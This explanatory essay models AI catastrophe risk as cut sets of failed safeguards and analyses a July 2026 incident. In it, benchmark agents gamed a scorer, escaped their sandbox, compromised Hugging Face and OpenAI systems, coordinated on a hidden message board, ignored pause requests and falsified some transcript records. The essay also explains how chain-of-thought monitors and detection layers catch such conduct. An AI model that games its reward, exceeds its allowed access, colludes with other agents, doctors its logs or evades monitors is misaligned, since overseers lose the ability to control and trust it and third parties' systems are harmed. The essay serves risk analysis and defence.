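Hostility also differs from a component failure when a developer runs many copies of one model. Suppose there are 1,000 copies of the capable system. If each copy's hostility is independent of the others', the probability that at least one causes a catastrophe is 63%. If either all the copies are hostile or none are, that probability is about 1%, because there is a 99% chance that none are hostile.

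### Systems that search without being hostile

An AI system can search for gaps in its safeguards without wishing anyone harm. If training has taught it to get a high score, it may treat a safeguard as another obstacle to that score.

A system that looks for ways past safeguards only to get a high score is less dangerous than a hostile one. It needs to defeat only the layers in its way and has no reason to continue once it has the score, so a catastrophe would be a side effect. But this behaviour may be far more common than hostility, because ordinary training can reward it. In an example from OpenAI, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

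The formula needs another term for these systems. Let g be the probability that a non-hostile system searches for gaps, and u the probability that its search leads to a catastrophe. For small h, this adds about g · u to the risk. If g is 0.5 and u is 0.001, the added risk is 0.0005. This is half the risk from hostility for the capable system, even though each search is a hundred times less likely to end in catastrophe than a hostile attack.

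### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a search of this kind reached another company's computers. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to break into software through a specified flaw. The agents ran without some of the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. They got out, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

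Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

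METR inferred that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found other ways to produce the correct answers, but expected the scorer to check their methods. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. It labeled the main motive as understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions and calls the agents' actions a "byproduct" of trying to solve the tests.

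Either motive fits the middle case better than the hostile one. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The attack did not serve its purpose, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents were trying to fool.

The incident also resembles the nearest unblocked strategy problem. After agent activity caused an outage, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found on 5 and 6 July and resumed its tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages and another route to the internet.

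OpenAI describes the cause as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. These could be treated as a cut set of order three, but OpenAI's figures show that the three events were connected rather than coincidental. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the board.

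The number of agents also mattered, because OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them. If each of 20,000 agents had a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a particular gap, there would be an 86% chance that at least one found it. Once the agents could share discoveries, only one had to find the gap for the others to know about it.

The incident shows that AI agents can combine weaknesses in several safeguards even without hostile intent. METR found that agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

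The evidence does not show that the models wanted to harm people or take lasting control, so it gives no direct estimate of h. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. It also relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and could not rule out that the copies had misled it.

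The tests also don't represent how people normally use these models. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that a model could become more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers.

### Limits on a hostile system

A hostile system might not be capable enough to find a workable cut set. The agents in the July incident made many mistakes. They spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, and some crashed their own runs in failed experiments. But they still got into Hugging Face despite being wrong about the scorer. Limited ability lowers k only while the ability stays limited, and OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

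AI systems with different goals might also obstruct each other, either by refusing to help or by reporting one another. OpenAI describes agents that ignored requests to pause and disrupted each other's work. Others refused to join the attack, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. But METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the probability that none did would have been about six in a million.

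The agents' similarity more easily explains their silence, since nearly all were copies of one model. Some also saw no way to contact anyone, which developers could change by giving agents a reporting channel. Models from rival companies might be more likely to expose each other, but this incident provides little evidence either way.

Detection is a stronger limit because it makes larger cut sets harder to complete, as guards do at a nuclear plant. If each step has an independent 30% chance of exposing the AI, the AI completes a cut set of order two 49% of the time and one of order six 12% of the time. Extra layers can therefore help even when the AI knows how to defeat each of them.

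An alert helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but, according to OpenAI, on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. If a monitor catches 95% of attacks and staff respond correctly to half of its alerts, the chance of stopping an attack is 47.5%.

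OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor with hindsight from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

The July agents were also easier to detect than a hostile system might be. METR found that they often reasoned about evading automatic checks but very rarely about evading people, and that they did not seem interested in disguising their chain of thought. A hostile system that knew people were reading its reasoning would have a motive to disguise it, so an estimate of d from the July records could be too high for such a system.

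Even the records may be unreliable. Agents falsified the record of at least one action in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, though all the cases it found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements conflict unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

### Defenders who search first

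Defenders can look for the same cut sets before a hostile AI does. OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously test their defences with their own AI agents, because agents can combine weaknesses that seem minor when people assess them separately. Defenders have some advantages in this search because they can read the system's design documents, test it without fear of detection and make changes before they deploy a model.

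A defender who fixes attack routes one at a time has to find all of them. If there are ten workable routes and the defender finds each independently with probability 0.9, the chance of finding all ten is 35%. Raising the probability for each route to 0.99 raises that chance to 90%. New software can also open new routes, so the defender has to keep searching.

Defenders can avoid much of this work by removing something that many routes have in common. In cut-set terms, they choose a path set and protect every event in it. Arbital similarly recommends designing an AI's goals to permit only approved kinds of action instead of prohibiting a growing list of bad ones. In early July, OpenAI blocked particular weaknesses in a service that its test environment shared, but agents found others within days. After linking its agents to the attack on 20 July, OpenAI removed the service from the environment.

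Removing a shared service means agents can no longer use it for legitimate work. Removal also blocks only the routes that pass through that service, so defenders still have to search for others. If they use AI agents for the search, the agents should not all be copies of the model under suspicion, because a hostile model could find a route and leave it out of its report.
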